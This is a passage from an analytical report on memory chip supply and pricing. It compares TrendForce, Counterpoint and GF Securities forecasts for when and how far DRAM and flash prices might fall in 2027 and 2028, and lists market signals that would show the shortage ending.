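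The supply outlook also differs between flash and DRAM. TrendForce expects the industry to produce 25–30% more bits of flash in 2027, because makers are adding factory capacity, stacking more layers and making more QLC. They plan to raise investment by 26.7% to $29.9 billion. DRAM output is growing too, but HBM will take a larger share of the wafers, which slows the growth of ordinary DRAM. In July, TrendForce cited this as a reason to expect DRAM to stay scarce in 2027, according to 第一财经's *集邦咨询：2027年下半年NAND Flash供给将趋向宽松 价格可能面临修正压力* (2026).

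TrendForce expects device makers to use up their stocks of cheaper memory during 2027, after which they will have to raise prices again and will sell fewer devices. They may also put less storage in each device to limit the price increase. Flash makers would then depend even more on data centers, just as Chinese data centers are ordering less.

TrendForce expects flash contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and the prices of all types to fall from the second quarter. In July, it had not expected flash to become easier to get until the second half of 2027, so in four months it moved its forecast of the turning point about two quarters earlier. It also lowered its forecast for flash price increases in the last quarter of 2026 from 15–20% to 8–13%. Flash spot prices had already fallen by more than 20% as distributors tried to clear their stocks.

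The fall could still be short. Evertiq reports that its length depends on how quickly Chinese cloud providers use up their stocks and whether China relaxes its restrictions on buying foreign AI processors. If the providers could suddenly buy more processors, they would need SSDs to go with them. In the United States, some large data centers planned for 2028 are still waiting for approval, and a change of policy after the midterm elections could delay them.

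### When might DRAM prices fall?

TrendForce published two scenarios for DRAM on November 27. In the main one, prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) says the fall starts in the first quarter of 2028 for all types of DRAM. In the pessimistic scenario, prices start to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to DoNews' *DRAM需求不确定性上升，2027下半年价格或转跌* (2026), an automated news brief. These dates are only one quarter apart, so the scenarios may differ more in how far prices fall.

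Memory buyers were rethinking their plans for 2027 and 2028 for several reasons. US policy might slow the construction of data centers, and international tensions could affect who can buy or rent advanced AI chips. Nvidia might also change how it helps finance "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI processors. If a neocloud can't borrow enough to buy processors, it won't order memory for them.

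Morales (2026), in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, contrasts TrendForce's forecast with the makers' later dates. But that forecast is consistent with Micron's January statement that relief would not come before 2028. TrendForce and SK Hynix agree that DRAM supply will be tight in 2027. They disagree mainly about whether AI demand will keep growing fast enough after that to use the new factories' output.

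Counterpoint also expects the change to come in 2028. Its research director Kang Kyung-soo said in October that new output from SK Hynix and Micron would start arriving in 2027, and more from Samsung and CXMT in 2028. Kang thought DRAM and flash prices could then fall by 20–30%, according to 황 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026]"2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어*. Herbst reports that Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expected new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and warned that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived.

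Kang expected cloud spending to slow at about the same time. Large technology companies used to spend less than half of the cash from their operations on data centers and other investments, but now spend over 80%, and Microsoft spends 96%. A company spending 96% can raise its investment by only about 4% without borrowing, unless its business brings in more cash. Kang thought the growth of this spending might drop to almost zero in 2028. In August, TrendForce still expected 50% growth in 2027, so growth would have to fall sharply within about a year.

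The companies could borrow, and their AI businesses might earn more than Kang expects. Kang's argument is still more informative than SK Hynix's, because it covers how customers will pay for the memory as well as how much they want.

### How far might prices fall?

The brokerage GF Securities (Hong Kong) also forecasts a fall in 2028, much steeper than Counterpoint's. After TrendForce's warning about demand, GF analyst Jeff Pu cut his forecast DRAM price increases for the four quarters of 2027 from 10%, 7%, 5% and 3% to 6%, 3%, 0% and 0%, which lowers the total rise over the year from about 27% to about 9%. In Pu's main scenario, prices then fall by half in 2028, from $16 to $8 a gigabyte, according to 金融界's *广发证券（香港）下调2027年DRAM合约价格涨幅预期，2028年基准情景常规DRAM价格或较2027年跌50%* (2026).

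The table applies these forecasts to the estimated 2027 average of 673, where 100 is the price in the summer of 2025.

| Forecast for 2028 | Change from 2027 | Price index in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | Down 20–30% | 470–540 |
| GF Securities, optimistic | Down 25% | 505 |
| GF Securities, main scenario | Down 50% | 335 |
| GF Securities, pessimistic | Down 75% | 170 |

Even after a 50% fall, DRAM would cost over three times as much as before the shortage. TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* mentions an analyst's prediction that "pre-AI pricing" could return, but warns readers not to be too optimistic. Of these forecasts, only Pu's pessimistic one comes close to those prices.

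Kang described a fall of 20–30% as a return toward normal, in which makers send more of their memory to phones and cars again. Counterpoint doesn't regard a fall of that size as a glut. But Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that by July some investors already feared record spending on AI data centers might lead to too much DRAM.

It is hard to know how much to trust these figures. TrendForce's first forecasts were much too low when prices were rising, and its flash forecast changed considerably between July and November. If forecasters underestimate how fast buyers panic, they may also miss a sudden drop in buying. But many large buyers now have long-term agreements, which could slow a fall if they have to keep buying the promised amounts.

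### Signs that the shortage is ending

Several measurements would show a real change in the DRAM market before the new factories are in full production:

- DRAM makers' stocks grow back toward the 13 to 17 weeks they held in late 2024. That would mean that they were no longer selling chips as fast as they made them.
- Spot prices stay below contract prices, and contract prices follow. Sellers were already cutting DRAM spot prices in November 2026, but Team Group was still paying well above the contract price that month. A premium of 30–50% can shrink a lot before buyers have any reason to demand cheaper contracts.
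- Customers try to get out of long-term agreements. The Chinese cuts to DRAM orders did not affect the amounts under contract. If American cloud providers asked to reduce theirs, the market would probably have changed much more.
- Cloud providers lower their spending plans for 2027, or keep them the same while memory gets cheaper. A delay caused by missing processors or electricity would also reduce memory orders.
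- Micron's Idaho factory produces wafers on time in mid-2027 and customers approve the chips. A delay would make relief in 2028 less likely, unless demand weakens first.

A drop in orders from PC makers would be less convincing, because they have built up large stocks. A company that normally uses one unit of memory a week and has six extra units can order 7 instead of 13 in a quarter without making fewer computers. Its orders fall 46%, then return to normal once the extra memory is gone. Discounts on unsold PCs can also be misleading, since a shop may cut the price of a laptop that isn't selling while its maker is paying more for the memory in the next one.
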